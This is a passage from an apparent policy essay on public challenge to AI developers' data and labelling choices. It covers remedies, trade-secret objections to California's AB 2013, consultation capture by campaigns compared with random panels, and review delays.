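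| A majority vote erased some annotators' labels | Refit the reward model on the original labels and repeat preference training | Recruit a different pool |
| The model writes one language badly | Train it further on text in that language | Lower the sampling exponent |
| The published record is wrong | Correct it and notify customers | Have an auditor check it before release |

Further training can take little compute compared with the original run. If a developer pretrained a model on 15 trillion tokens, training it on another 50 billion tokens in a neglected language would take about 0.3% of the original compute. The extra training could make the model worse in other languages, so the reviewer should ask for results in those languages too. Refitting the reward model is possible only if the developer kept the unmerged labels, which is a good reason to require developers to keep them.

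When no easy fix works, the developer can commit to a specific change in the next run, with a date and a test that outsiders can repeat. This does little for people the current model serves badly, and the developer might owe them something in the meantime, such as a plain warning about the model's quality in their language.

### Objections to outside challenge

Developers object that their mixtures are trade secrets. xAI calls AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports, and argues that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what to collect. California replies that the law requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to reveal.

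The objection is partly right about exact mixtures, since a good one can save a lot of compute, as the Olmix experiments showed. It is much weaker for the number of labels per annotator, the method of merging them or the averaging rule, because a rival would learn little from these details. A company could publish them and show the exact mixture to an auditor bound to confidentiality. The public would then have to trust the auditor, but that is better than relying on the company's word alone.

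Organised groups could also capture the process. Suppose a chatbot has a million users, and a campaign persuades 5,000 of them to demand a change. If 0.5% of the other users respond to an open consultation, the campaign supplies about half of the responses. A random panel of 500 users would include only two or three of the campaign's supporters. Panels therefore give a better estimate of what users want, and their members have less opportunity to coordinate false answers than participants in an open vote. But a group of 5,000 users with a serious grievance would also have only two or three seats. It seems best to let anyone raise a complaint with evidence, and to use a random panel, with extra members from the affected group, when the remedy depends on values.

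Few people can judge a sampling exponent, as developers may also point out, but the public can judge a trade-off such as four more points on a Swahili test for one fewer on an English test, if someone has measured it. Experts must establish that this is the real trade-off and that no better one is available. Members of the public also have expertise that developers need. BigScience, for example, relied on fluent speakers to avoid errors that automatic language filters make.

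Delay is the hardest objection to answer. California enacted AB 2013 in September 2024, and more than two years later a court was still considering whether to block it. A developer may replace a model several times in that period, so a ruling could arrive after the model has been replaced. If every complaint could stop a release, opponents could file complaints just to obstruct. A review could instead take place while the model stays in use, with a fixed deadline and a ruling that also applies to the next training run. Reviewers would suspend a model only for serious harm that a later correction could not repair. The developer would have to keep its labels, identifiers and intermediate models until the deadline for complaints had passed, so that it could still carry out a late ruling.
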